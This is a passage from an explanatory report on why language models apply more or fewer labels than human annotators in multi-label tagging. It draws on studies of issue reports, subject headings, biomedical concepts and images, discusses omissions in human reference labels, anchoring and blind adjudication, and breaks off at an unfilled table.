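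The recommendation study *AgenticTagger* (2026) found the same growth when a model gave exactly three keywords to each of 210,000 documents. The model produced about 90,000 distinct keywords, but 76% of them appeared on only one document, so they couldn't help anyone find related documents.

### Free labels for software issues

In open tagging without a fixed count, both quantities can grow. For *LabelMate*, Johnston, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 16,500 issue reports, which are bug reports and requests for changes, from 30 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Three small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, labelled the 13,210 older reports without a list. Johnston and colleagues prompted the models for reusable labels describing the type of issue and its domain, giving examples of labels that would be too specific but none of good ones. Before counting the labels,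 they removed differences in capitals, hyphens and underscores.

| | Labels per report | Distinct labels | Share of distinct labels used on one report only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.72 | 5,925 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.94 | 8,020 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.97 | 7,552 | 64% |
| Union of the three models | 8.14 | 14,960 | 63% |
| Developers | 1.89 | median of 124 per project | – |

The average of 8.14 labels per report counts the distinct labels from all three models combined, and no single model gave nearly that many. Gemma gave 1.4 times as many labels per report as the developers, Qwen 1.6 times and Llama 2.6 times, while the combined set has 4.3 times as many. The combined set is so large because the models rarely chose the same words. Their three averages add up to 10.63, so removing repeats cut only 2.49 labels per report.

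The developers' figure of 1.89 excludes labels about an issue's status, priority or software version, which a model could not be expected to infer from the text. Excluding only the status labels gives a figure of 2.05 on the 3,290 newer reports.

It would be misleading to set the models' 14,960 distinct labels against the developers' 124, because the 124 is for one project and the 14,960 covers thirty. Thirty lists of 124 labels with no overlap would contain about 3,700. Each model exceeded that on its own, though by a factor of about two, not a hundred. (A few projects with very long lists could make the developers' true total larger.)

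The 63% is a share of the distinct labels, not of all the labels applied to reports. About 9,400 labels each appeared on only one report, but the models applied labels roughly 107,500 times in total, so these one-off labels make up only 9% of the labels a reader would see on the reports. Their main effect is to make the list of labels too long to browse or filter by. Johnston and colleagues don't give the equivalent share for the developers' labels, some of which probably appear only once too.

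The table also shows that the number of labels per report is only loosely related to the number of distinct labels. Llama gave 66% more labels per report than Qwen but produced only 6% more distinct labels. Gemma and Qwen had similar label counts, but Qwen used 27% more distinct labels.

### A shorter list and retrieved labels

To build a usable list, Johnston and colleagues first dropped the 8,788 labels that only one model had given to only one report. They grouped the remaining 6,172 by meaning into 529 clusters and kept the most frequent label from each, so that "enhancement" replaced "improvement", "suggestion" and "proposal". Finally, they removed 254 labels they judged non-descriptive, such as the names of databases and programming languages, which left 275. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly used clustering to reduce nearly 14 million distinct tags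 to about 33,000 concepts.

Restricting models to a closed list of 275 labels doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels they apply per report. On the same 13,210 reports, switching from open tagging to the list lowered Llama's average from 4.94 labels to 3.72 and Qwen's from 2.97 to 2.31, but raised Gemma's from 2.72 to 3.32. Perhaps the list led Gemma to add labels that it would not have generated without it.

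The second part of the remedy is retrieval, in which the system finds the three older reports most similar to each new one, collects their labels and asks the model to choose only from those. Qwen had labelled the older reports, and a larger model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, had removed the 13% of labels it rated inaccurate. Qwen then labelled the newer reports, and DeepSeek-R1 rated the results.

| | Labels per report | Labels rated accurate | Reports with only accurate labels |
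|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, full list of 275 | 2.36 | 86.7% | 73.4% |
| Qwen, retrieved labels only | 1.99 | 89.8% | 81.3% |
| Developers | 1.89 | 86.8% | 73.6% |

Retrieval brings the label count close to the developers' and raises accuracy by three percentage points. The accuracy gain is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepSeek-R1, which rated the labels, had also filtered the ones available, so retrieval favours labels of a kind the model accepts. One of the researchers agreed with its ratings on 72 of 80 sampled labels, so the ratings aren't arbitrary. But "accuracy" here means precision, so missing labels don't lower it.

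Multiplying out the table gives 2.04 accurate and 0.32 inaccurate labels per report for Qwen with the full list, and 1.79 and 0.20 with retrieval. About 70% of the net reduction was therefore in labels that DeepSeek-R1 rated accurate.

A separate experiment, which used the projects' own label lists and took the developers' labels as the reference, is more convincing. Given a project's full list, Gemma applied 2.60 labels per report, Llama 3.40 and Qwen 1.84, while the developers applied 2.05. Given only the labels of six or seven similar past reports, all three models applied between 1.86 and 1.96. F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.54 for Gemma, from 0.35 to 0.50 for Llama and from 0.43 to 0.55 for Qwen. Johnston and colleagues chose the number of retrieved reports that gave the best F1 on these same test reports, which inflates the results a little, but hardly enough to explain gains this large.

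The retrieved labels reflect a project's tagging habits. If its developers usually tag a certain kind of request as "type: task" and nothing else, a model given only the labels of similar requests has little opportunity to add "theme: containers". The extra label might still have been correct. In 24 of 67 sampled reports, at least one model setup gave a more technically detailed description than the developers had.

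### Lists too long to print

Library subject headings come from a closed list, but the list is too long to fit in a prompt, so a model has to write headings from memory and the task is open in practice. In *A Hybrid Framework for Subject Analysis*, Liu, Thomale and colleagues (2025) gave five models the titles and abstracts of 2,100 books and asked for Library of Congress headings, a vocabulary of about 318,500 terms. The models' averages ranged from 5.6 headings per book (GPT-3.5) to 14.9 (Llama 3.1 8B). Library records typically have one to six headings, and the published precision and recall imply that the records for these books average between two and three.

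This study addressed Llama's invented headings and its excess headings separately. Replacing every invented heading with the closest real one put all of Llama's output on the official list, but only lowered the average from 14.89 headings per book to 14.69. To reduce the count, the researchers trained a simple regression to predict how many headings a book should have and put that number in the prompt. Llama's average fell to 3.14. Precision rose from 0.08 to 0.21, but recall fell from 0.43 to 0.29, so the shorter label sets also left out some correct headings.

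*Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?* (Kähler, Konermann and colleagues, 2026) tested a system at the German National Library in which several language models propose subject terms. A search step maps the proposals to a list of 204,056 terms, and the system ranks the matching terms. The number of labels depends on where the library cuts off the ranking. With the best cutoff for each system, the language models had an F1 of 0.38 against the catalogue when working from book titles, compared with 0.47 for the best conventionally trained classifier. But when librarians rated the top five suggestions by how useful they would be for finding the book, the language models scored higher, 0.58 to 0.53 on a combined score. The librarians rated different books for each system, so this is not a direct comparison, but it suggests that some terms that count as errors under the cataloguing rules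 would help readers.

Long lists can also lead to under-labelling. In *Code Like Humans*, Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025) built a system that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to clinical notes from a list of more than 70,000. They found that it systematically assigns some of these codes too rarely.

### Biomedical concepts and inference beyond the text

*Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (Liu, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) used language models to tag scientific passages with concepts from two biomedical ontologies, which are structured lists where broader concepts contain narrower ones. One covers abnormal physical traits and has 18,354 relevant concepts. The other covers biological processes involved in disturbances of the body's internal balance and has 29,367.

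Their pipeline first breaks a passage into short claims. Llama 3 8B names the concepts involved in each claim, and a search step matches each name to the nearest concept in the ontology. GPT-4o-mini then removes irrelevant candidates and adds concepts that seem to be missing. For the biological processes, it also checks the result against a summary of the human annotation guidelines.

Dividing recall by precision again gives the ratio of model labels to reference labels. For biological processes, the model's first candidates included about ten times as many labels as the humans had given (62.4% recall, 6.3% precision). Filtering reduced this to about twice as many. For physical traits, the number of first candidates matched the human total (53.0% on both measures), and the same filters, without the guideline check, left about a third fewer labels than the humans had given.

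Part of the difference comes from the human labels. The annotators of physical traits often marked a specific term together with its broader parents, and averaged 6.2 labels per abstract. The passages on biological processes averaged only 2.2. Their annotations date from 2010 and used a different ontology, and Liu, Nishida and colleagues kept only the terms that also belong to the new one. The reference labels therefore could not include a concept that exists only in the newer ontology.

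To see what the surplus labels were, Liu, Nishida and colleagues drew 20 passages on biological processes at random and checked every apparent false positive by hand. The reference had 37 concepts for these passages, and the model had added 104 others. The study gives the results as percentages of all 104, which correspond to these counts:

| Type of apparent false positive | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
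| Context over-generalization | 31 | 29.8% |
| Inferential overreach | 28 | 26.9% |
| Supported by the passage but missing from the reference | 18 | 17.3% |
| Lexical triggering | 11 | 10.6% |
| Granularity mismatch | 11 | 10.6% |
| Semantic scope shift | 5 | 4.8% |

In context over-generalization, the passage mentions one part or result of a process, and the model tags the whole process. In an invented example, a passage mentions scar tissue without describing any healing, and the model tags it "wound healing". In inferential overreach, the model adds a causal step that the passage doesn't contain. If a passage only said that mice without a certain gene were heavier, the label "disrupted fat metabolism" would add an explanation that isn't in the text. These two types account for 59 of the 86 real errors, or 69%.

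The other errors have less to do with reasoning. In lexical triggering, a word sets off a habitual association, as when "testis" leads to the label "male gonad development". In a granularity mismatch, the model picks a concept from the right branch of the ontology that is too broad or too narrow. In a semantic scope shift, it picks a concept from the wrong branch, such as memory instead of learning.

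The pipeline's design probably encouraged inferential overreach. When GPT-4o-mini sorts the candidates, it may keep concepts that an expert could plausibly infer from domain knowledge, even if the passage doesn't logically require them. Liu, Nishida and colleagues wanted these implicit concepts because biomedical texts often leave them unstated. But useful inferences are hard to separate from overreach, and a stricter instruction might have removed many of the 28 cases along with some correct labels. Liu, Nishida and colleagues did not report these error types for other versions of the instruction.

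Adding the 18 missing labels would expand the reference from 37 concepts to 55, but this would account for only part of the over-labelling. The model gave at least 104 labels, which is at least 1.9 times as many as the enlarged reference contains, compared with 2.8 times for the original. The 17.3% is also imprecise because there were so few cases. Even if the 104 labels were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 26%. The reviewers also looked for missing concepts only among the model's own suggestions, so they could not find any that both the model and the original annotators had overlooked.

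The large datasets that the full pipeline later produced have fewer labels per abstract than the human-labelled data, but more distinct concepts. For physical traits, the machine-labelled abstracts average 3.6 labels each, compared with 6.2 in the human-labelled set, and contain 12,725 distinct concepts instead of 431. Much of that variety comes from the choice of texts, because the researchers searched for abstracts on each concept in turn.

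### Candidate tags for images

With a few hundred labels, a model can consider every one, either by reading the whole list or by answering a yes-or-no question about each. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods using Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text. It used two collections of photographs: COCO, which has 80 object categories and an average of 2.9 human labels per image, and a version of Objects365 with 251 categories and an average of 6.3 labels per image.

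Xie and colleagues also tried an open question about what the image shows, but some correct answers, such as "van" and "banner", were not on the list. Of the closed formats, the full list found more of the objects, while separate yes-or-no questions led to fewer false labels. They suggest that a model writing a list relies on which objects usually appear together, so it may add "bus" to the labels for a street scene with cars.

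TagLLM uses a list to find candidate labels and yes-or-no questions to check them. ChatGPT first groups categories that often occur together. Qwen3-VL receives one group at a time and names the objects it finds, and the system merges the answers. It then checks each candidate separately, using a clearer description of the category. GPT-4o writes these descriptions, which give the category's broader class, rule out similar-looking categories and resolve double meanings. In Objects365, for instance, "mask" means a face mask and "marker" means a marker pen.

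The published precision and recall again give the number of model labels for every human label. These are the figures for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 1.44 | 2.16 |
| Yes-or-no question for every category | 1.21 | 1.75 |
| TagLLM | 1.06 | 1.12 |

The 30-billion-parameter version of TagLLM had a ratio of 1.00 on both collections, but on Objects365 about a third of its labels were wrong by the human reference, and it missed about a third of the human labels. The COCO reference is also inclusive, because it contains every label that any of eight people gave an image, except those that a later check rejected.

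Xie and colleagues then trained a conventional image classifier on each set of labels and tested it against human labels. On COCO, the classifier trained on human labels scored 83.3 in mean average precision. The classifier trained on labels from the best plain prompting method scored 2.5 points lower, and the one trained on TagLLM's labels scored 0.5 points lower, so TagLLM closed 80% of the gap. On Objects365, TagLLM reduced the gap from 3.7 points to 1.4, or by about 60%.

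This test is a weak measure of label counts, because mean average precision depends only on how the classifier ranks the images within each category. A classifier can rank the images with a bus above those without one and still label far too many images as having a bus once someone sets a threshold. On Objects365, the full-list prompt produced more than twice as many labels as the humans did, yet the classifier trained on the prompt's labels reached a mean average precision of 43.3, about 89% of the score with human labels.

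## Chat messages, car adverts and AI incidents: are the extra labels mistakes?

Suppose a customer writes that the pasta was excellent and that somebody eventually brought the bread. The human annotator tags the review with "food", and the model tags it with "food" and "service". Precision and F1 count the "service" label as a false positive. That may be correct if the tagging rules require an explicit remark about the staff. But the annotator may have stopped after the obvious label, in which case the model is right and the reference is incomplete.

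Researchers should try to suppress the extra labels if they are errors, but not if they are correct labels that human annotators missed, because suppressing those would teach the model to leave out the same things people do.

The extra labels in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) were mistakes, at least by that study's own rules. The study used a language model to check whether texts written by medical language models gave a patient a sensitive diagnosis. A human annotator who could not see the results labelled 300 of these texts, 50 for each of six diagnoses. The checking model marked the diagnosis as present in 51 texts, including all 32 that the annotator marked. In 15 of the 19 extra cases, the checking model cited only symptoms as evidence. Of its 18 symptom-only verdicts, 3 were right, compared with 29 of the other 33. Someone who counts a clear enough list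 of symptoms as a diagnosis would find fewer mistakes.

In other cases, only some of the extra labels are mistakes. In the biomedical audit by Liu and colleagues, 17% of the apparent false positives were concepts missing from the reference annotations. Some reference annotations, including one set for political texts, omit secondary labels by design.

### Labels that the original annotators left out

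*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that human annotators leave out labels that apply. The paper comes from Duolingo, where characters in the language-learning app speak short sentences, and each sentence should suit its speaker. Nine labels record what a sentence implies about the speaker: male, female, child, adult, elderly, parent, meat-eater, vegetarian and serious. The French for "I'm a vegetarian, like my mother" gets two labels, vegetarian and female, because the French word for "vegetarian" has a feminine ending. Most sentences imply none of these things about the speaker.

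Over a long period, language experts had labelled about 195,000 texts under brief guidelines, usually for only some of the nine labels. Gao and colleagues wrote fuller guidelines, using GPT-4o to summarise patterns in the existing labels. One trained annotator per language then relabelled about 3,000 of these texts in 11 languages without seeing any model output, and a senior expert reviewed some of the results.

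Measured against the new annotations, the original ones had precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but recall was often around 0.5. When the original annotators applied a label, it was nearly always right, but they often left it off about half of the texts that should have had it. For example, a model applied the label "vegetarian" to "This doesn't look vegetarian!" (written in Italian), but the original annotators had not. Scored against annotations this incomplete, a perfect annotator would have a precision of about 0.5 and would seem to apply twice as many labels as it should.

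The true omission rate is probably not that high, because Gao and colleagues chose the subset for disagreement. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label the texts, then sampled about twice as many texts where it disagreed with the original annotators as texts where it agreed. This was a sensible use of limited annotation time, but it distorts recall. In an invented example, the label "vegetarian" belongs on 500 of 10,000 texts, and the annotators gave it to 450 of them. The sample contains all 100 disagreements and 50 randomly drawn agreements.

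| Who gave the label | All texts | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators and model, correctly | 410 | 2 |
| Annotators only, correctly | 40 | 40 |
| Model only, correctly | 40 | 40 |
| Model only, wrongly | 20 | 20 |
| Neither, although it belongs | 10 | 0 |
| Neither, correctly | 9,480 | 48 |
| Annotators' recall | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Annotators' precision | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The annotators' recall falls from 0.90 to 0.51, although their labels are the same, because the sample contains only disagreements. It includes every omission that the model caught but excludes most of the labels that the annotators got right, because the model applied those labels too.

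An earlier step in *WhoSaidIt* has the opposite effect. Before looking for disagreements, Gao and colleagues assembled a roughly balanced set for each label, which kept a larger share of the texts that already had the label than of those without it, the only texts where it could have been omitted. The published figures are not enough to correct for both steps and estimate recall for the whole collection.

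Some omissions also reflect a change in the rules. The old guideline for "adult" focused on things like alcohol, coffee and references to a spouse, and the new one adds professional, financial and civic responsibilities. An annotator who left a sentence about a tax return unlabelled may have followed the old rule correctly. The new rules for gender are stricter, because annotators can no longer infer a speaker's gender from a partner's.

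The gender figures don't fit together, either. Gao and colleagues report recall above 0.8 for both male and female, and at most one of the nine labels can have precision below 0.9. At least one of the two gender labels must therefore have both high recall and high precision, so its Cohen's kappa (a chance-corrected agreement score for two annotators) between old and new labels should be above 0.8. The published kappas are 0.23 for male and 0.17 for female. If the old annotators had often inferred gender from a partner, that could explain the low kappas, but precision would then be low. The recall figures are best treated as rough.

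Even when human annotators omit labels, a model does not necessarily apply more labels than they do. On the balanced test set, Claude applied fewer labels than the original annotators in six of nine categories, as calculated from the ratio of recall to precision. It used "female" about half as often and "child" a third as often, and its largest surplus was 12%, for "adult". The models that Gao and colleagues tested also added some labels wrongly, such as labelling a speaker as a parent because the sentence mentioned somebody's mom. Extra "meat-eater" labels were partly intended, because the prompt included an instruction to apply that label whenever the model was unsure, to protect vegetarian users.

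### Car adverts, where people gave the surplus

In *Auto-Features*, people and a model linked phrases in car adverts to catalogue features, and the people applied more labels. Across 5,440 records, people and the model linked no feature or one feature about equally often, but the model linked fewer features on the records with many links. An audit of disagreements on those records found that most came from people adding features that the phrase only implied, or linking the wrong ones. One of the two annotators whom the researchers later removed had linked the word "Alarm" to a 12-volt power socket and a leather-trimmed steering wheel.

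An early prompt told the model to link only clear matches, and the ratio of recall to precision implies that it gave about 68% as many links as the human reference. The final prompt asked for every candidate that the evidence supported, but the model still gave only about 80% as many.

| | Two humans | Human and model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 52.5% | 67.2% |
| Krippendorff's alpha with MASI | 0.556 | 0.679 |
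| 95% interval for alpha | 0.463–0.642 | 0.653–0.706 |
| Data | 118 pairs from 108 tasks | 1,301 records |

The model agrees with people more than they agree with each other, and the intervals for alpha do not overlap. But those intervals only cover chance variation within each sample. If the 108 tasks that two people shared were harder than average, that would lower the agreement between people. Comparing the model with people on the same 108 tasks would remove this problem.

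Of the 118 human pairs, 56 disagreed, and in 53 of those one person had linked features that the other left unlinked. *Auto-Features* calls this under-linking, but a difference in the number of links doesn't show who was wrong. The person with more links may have been thorough, or may have been bundling, as the audit found on the many-link records.

A second audit also found labels that people had missed. The researchers trained a small model on the larger model's links and tested it on 210 adverts that people had labelled. The small model linked 674 features that the people had not and missed 962 that they had, so it made 288 fewer links overall, or about 1.4 fewer per advert. The researchers examined 60 of the disagreements and traced roughly a third to errors in the human labels. Many of the model's extra labels were correct. For example, it linked the word "Immobiliser" to the feature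 of that name, which the annotators had not done. Some of its omissions were also correct. For example, it did not link "DAB Radio" to an exterior styling pack, as the annotators had.

Correcting the reference could therefore widen or narrow the count gap. Adding the features people overlooked would increase the small model's shortfall, while removing their wrong links would reduce it. With 60 cases and no published split by direction, the audit can't show which effect is greater.

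*Auto-Features* also had two newer models judge 1,445 of the larger model's links on records that no person had linked. Claude Fable 5.2 rejected 1.5% of them and GPT-6 Astra rejected 2.3%. On other records, about 21% of the larger model's links had counted as wrong when compared with the human reference. Part of that difference may come from links that people missed, but the standard for the judges was also lenient. They could reject a link only if they were confident it was wrong, and a broader feature than the one mentioned was acceptable. They did not look for missing links.

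### Responses to AI incidents

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) studied how companies, courts and regulators respond when AI systems cause harm, using 9,705 incident records, each based on one news article. GPT-5-mini first listed the responses reported in each article and then assigned the list up to five of 32 labels, such as "Incident Investigation" or "Court & Law Enforcement Interventions". Two people labelled 300 of these lists under the same instructions, without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

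Popchanovska and colleagues report a pooled Jaccard overlap, which is the total number of shared labels divided by the total number of distinct labels across the 300 records. The overlap is 0.66 between the two annotators, 0.76 between the model and the first annotator, and 0.81 between the model and the second. The model therefore agrees with each annotator more than they agree with each other. This could happen if the model mostly applies labels that both people would accept, while each person adds some that the other doesn't.

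From the published figures, we can also calculate how many labels each of the three annotators gave. For any two annotators, the number of shared labels plus the number of distinct labels equals the sum of their totals, because that sum counts each shared label twice.

Annotator 1 + annotator 2 = 931 + 1,417 = 2,348
Model + annotator 1 = 941 + 1,242 = 2,183
Model + annotator 2 = 1,059 + 1,306 = 2,365

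Solving the three equations gives 1,100 labels for the model, 1,083 for annotator 1 and 1,265 for annotator 2, or 3.67, 3.61 and 4.22 per record. The model's count is between the two human counts and 6% below their average. Annotator 2 gave 17% more labels than annotator 1, so whether the model under-labels or matches people depends mostly on which annotator it is compared with.

The five-label limit probably helps to keep the totals close. The averages are around four, so many records must be at or near the limit, with little or no room for a person or a model to add more. The totals also don't show differences between individual labels. The model used "Societal Impact Assessment" 18 times, while the annotators used it 29 and 38 times. It used the label for denials and defensive statements 25 times, compared with the annotators' 32 and 30.

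Popchanovska and colleagues chose the sample so that each label appeared between 10 and 50 times among the model's answers. For a rare label, this brings in many of the records where the model applied it and few of those where the model missed it. The sample therefore overrepresents the model's extra labels relative to its omissions, and its counts may not hold for the full 6,893 classified records.

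Another limit is that the annotators labelled the model's list of responses, not the article. If the list left out a lawsuit, neither the people nor the model could label it, and this would count as agreement. A separate check of 100 articles by another model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 87% of the listed responses faithful to the source. It also confirmed all 26 cases in which GPT-5-mini had found no response, but it did not measure how many responses were missing from the other lists.

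### When annotators see the model's labels

Many projects show annotators a model's labels and ask them to correct any mistakes, because this seems easier than labelling from scratch. But people tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring, so the corrected labels may look like a human reference while still reflecting the model's choices.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses recorded in advance. The 410 crowd workers produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and each person took part in only one condition. A control group saw only the excerpt. Three other groups also saw GPT-4's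 labels, which appeared as "suggested tags" below the text for one group, as tags openly attributed to AI for another, and already highlighted in the form for the third.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels that at least 3 of 5 people gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4 labels that at least 4 of 5 gave | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4 labels that all 5 gave | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority | 0.47 | 0.79 |

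GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its F1 rose by 0.32 only because the reference changed. (The 0.79 comes from the group that saw plain suggested tags.) Similarly, Llama 3.1 70B's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the reference came from people who had seen Llama's labels.

Anchoring can also hide over-labelling. The published frequencies add up to 334 labels for the control group's majority vote and 458 for GPT-4, a surplus of 37%. If people who saw GPT-4's suggestions confirmed 81% of them, those labels alone would number about 370, more than the control group's total. This estimate is approximate because the 81% is an average over excerpts. A researcher who had only the corrected labels would see a smaller surplus and might conclude that the model labels much as people do.

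The change was large enough to alter which personal reasons for health decisions ranked as most and least common. In the control group, "basing decisions on data" was the least common, with 4 uses. Among people who saw GPT-4's suggested tags, it had 19 uses and tied for second place. According to the published counts, GPT-4 used the label only 12 times, so people must also have applied it to excerpts where the model did not suggest it.

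Perhaps the suggestions reminded people of labels they would otherwise have overlooked. This would be the human-omission explanation again, and the published scores don't rule it out. Schroeder and colleagues compared the two models' labels with each other and found an average F1 of 0.62, which is about what one would expect if each model matched a common truth at 0.79 and their errors were independent (0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.62). A better test would be to score Llama's labels against those of the people who saw GPT-4's. Llama's score should rise too if these people had only recovered overlooked labels, but much less if they had mostly copied GPT-4.

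Even if some of the accepted labels were right, the corrected reference is not independent of the model, so it can't be used to test the model fairly. Schroeder and colleagues point out that crowd workers may also be easier to influence than specialists.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found less anchoring in a smaller check. Two annotators reviewed a model's yes-or-no sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts, and agreement with the model was between 70% and 80%. When they worked without seeing the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. Two people and 40 texts are not much evidence, and agreement on yes-or-no answers is a poor guide to label counts.

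Some projects involve the model less directly. *Auto-Features* started from phrases that a Gemini model had marked in the adverts, and annotators then added missed phrases and split wrongly joined ones. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators made their own judgments before seeing the model's output, which better protects the labels from its influence, although the model still affected which texts they relabelled.

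### Blind adjudication

To find out what a surplus consists of, researchers can ask people to judge a random sample of the disputed labels without knowing who gave them. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Draw separate random samples of the extra labels, which only the model gave, and the missing labels, which only the reference has. Record how many of each there are in the full data.
2. Mix in some labels that both gave and some plausible ones that neither gave.
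3. Show the adjudicators one item, one label and its written definition at a time, in random order. Hide where the label came from and any explanation the model wrote.
4. Have at least two people judge each case independently, with "unclear" as a permitted answer.

Let q be the share of extra labels that the adjudicators accept, and r the share of missing labels that they reject. The extra labels that remain errors are then (1 − q) × FP, and the missing labels that the model should have given are (1 − r) × FN. This gives a corrected version of the count gap:

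corrected gap = [(1 − q) × FP − (1 − r) × FN] / items

Suppose Model A from the restaurant example tags 10,000 reviews at the same rates as before, with 7,000 extra labels and 1,000 missing ones. The uncorrected gap is 0.60 labels per review. The adjudicators judge 200 of each. They accept 60 of the extra labels, so q is 0.3, and reject 80 of the missing ones, so r is 0.4. The corrected gap is (4,900 − 600) / 10,000 = 0.43 labels per review. Human omission explains some of the surplus, but most of it is real over-labelling.

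With 200 extra labels, the 95% interval for q runs from about 24% to 37%. If r is exact, this puts the corrected gap between about 0.38 and 0.47. With only 50 extra labels, the interval for q would be 19% to 44%.

Many audits cover only the extra labels. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), a model applied several labels more often than the researchers had expected from a human-coded test set. One researcher then checked a random sample of 60 passages per label from those the model had marked. This shows how often the model's labels are wrong, but it can't reveal labels that the model missed. The researcher also read the model's explanations to locate the relevant text. Only the passage itself was supposed to count, but the researchers acknowledge that the explanations may still have influenced the judgments.

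Asking people about a label can lead them to accept it, so step 2 includes plausible labels that neither side gave. Someone who would never have thought to tag a review with "service" may agree that it fits when asked. If adjudicators accept 25% of these unused labels, a 30% acceptance rate for the model's extra labels is weak evidence that the model was right. The unused labels need to be plausible, for instance ones that often occur with the item's existing labels, because most randomly chosen labels would be too easy to reject.

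Checking a random sample of the remaining empty cells also tests the formula's assumption that both sides were right wherever they both left a label out. In the restaurant data, 31,000 cells are empty on both sides. If 1% of them should contain a label, that adds only 0.03 labels per review to the true count. With a list of 80 labels and about three applied per item, the same 1% would add almost 0.8 labels per item, enough to cancel many of the surpluses in the studies above.

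Adjudication works poorly when people don't share an understanding of the label. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, the study of election posts, six models applied the label "speculation" to between 33% and 59% of posts. Human annotators had an average alpha of only 0.15 on this label, and how often they used it depended more on their political ideology than it did for any other label. The models differ too much for all of them to be correcting the same human omissions. But with agreement this low, two new adjudicators would probably disagree about many of the same posts. A larger panel could estimate what share of people would apply the label to each post, but it couldn't show that a particular extra label was a mistake.

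## Writing labels one after another: how a model decides when to stop

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of this process, explains that one token in the vocabulary stands for the end of the sequence, and the response is essentially complete once the software picks that token.

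When a model tags a restaurant review, it might write "food" and then either a comma, which leads to another label, or a bracket, which closes the list. If it writes a comma and then "service", the next token is again either a comma or a bracket. The label count is the number of labels written before the closing bracket, and the model doesn't output that number directly.

### The probability of continuing

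Suppose, as an invented example, that a model always writes at least one label, and after each label it writes another with the same probability, c. The probability of exactly n labels is then cⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − c), and the mean label count is 1/(1 − c). With c = 1/6 the mean is 1.2, as for the humans in the restaurant example, and with c = 4/9 it is 1.8, as for Model A.

| | c = 1/6 | c = 4/9 |
|---|---|---|
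| 1 label | 83% | 56% |
| 2 labels | 14% | 25% |
| 3 labels | 2% | 11% |
| 4 or more labels | under 1% | 9% |
| Mean label count | 1.2 | 1.8 |

These figures assume that the software draws each token at random, according to its probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token instead, so the model stops after one label whenever c is below one half, and continues to the end of the list or the length limit whenever c is above it. Raising c from 4/9 to 5/9 raises the average under random drawing from 1.8 labels to 2.25, but it takes greedy decoding from exactly one label to every label on the list. A small difference in c can therefore determine whether the model under-labels or over-labels.

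In practice, c varies with the text and with the labels already on the list, but greedy decoding still adds a label only when c is above one half. Suppose a reworded prompt raises c from 0.45 to 0.55 on 40 of 100 reviews, and no review can have more than two labels. Random drawing then adds about four labels in total, while greedy decoding adds 40.

### Probabilities at each label

Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, examined how open models go through this process. They used three datasets with human labels:

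| | 0 labels | 1 label | 2 labels | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, merged into 7 emotions | 29% | 62% | 8% | 1% |
| MFRC, Reddit comments with 6 moral concerns | 78% | 18% | 3% | under 1% |
| SemEval, English tweets with 11 emotions | 1% | 13% | 40% | 46% |

The fourth dataset, Boxes, has objectively correct answers. It consists of synthetic descriptions of objects moving between boxes, and the model has to list what a box contains.

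Of the texts that humans gave at least one label, about 13% have a second label in GoEmotions, compared with 87% in SemEval. A model that nearly always stopped after one label would therefore roughly match the human label count in GoEmotions but fall far short of it in SemEval.

The main experiments used Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in three versions: the base model, which has only learned to continue text; the Instruct model, which was trained further to follow instructions; and an Instruct model that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on the human labels in each dataset. The prompt contained ten worked examples, and the model answered with a list of labels in JSON, a standard data format. At the start of each label, Ma and colleagues took the scores for the first token of every possible label and used softmax to convert only those scores into probabilities. They then compared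 the steps where the model wrote its last label with the steps where it wrote earlier ones.

Reading only each label's first token works if every label starts with a different one. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) gives the example of the banking labels card_arrived and card_declined, which share a beginning. The paper arranges the labels' tokens in a tree and runs the model at each fork, which takes several runs.

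Ma and colleagues found that one label usually had nearly all the probability. The 8-billion-parameter base model was an exception on SemEval, where its top label most often had a probability of around 40%. For the 70-billion-parameter Instruct and fine-tuned models, the top label's probability was close to 100% at both the first and the second label. Larger models also had lower entropy, meaning their probabilities were more concentrated. The Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern, as did Medusa, a model that predicts several tokens at once.

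Both kinds of further training made the models' probabilities more concentrated. This is unsurprising for supervised fine-tuning, which rewards a model for putting all its probability on the next token of the given answer. The evidence on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers, is less direct because it comes from comparing base models with their instruction-following versions. Those versions are trained with a mix of methods, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect is due to reinforcement learning.

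If the first step's probabilities showed how well each label fits, the label in second place should usually be the next one on the list. Ma and colleagues measured how often this happened when the model went on to write a second label:

| | 8B base | 8B Instruct | 8B fine-tuned | 70B base | 70B Instruct | 70B fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
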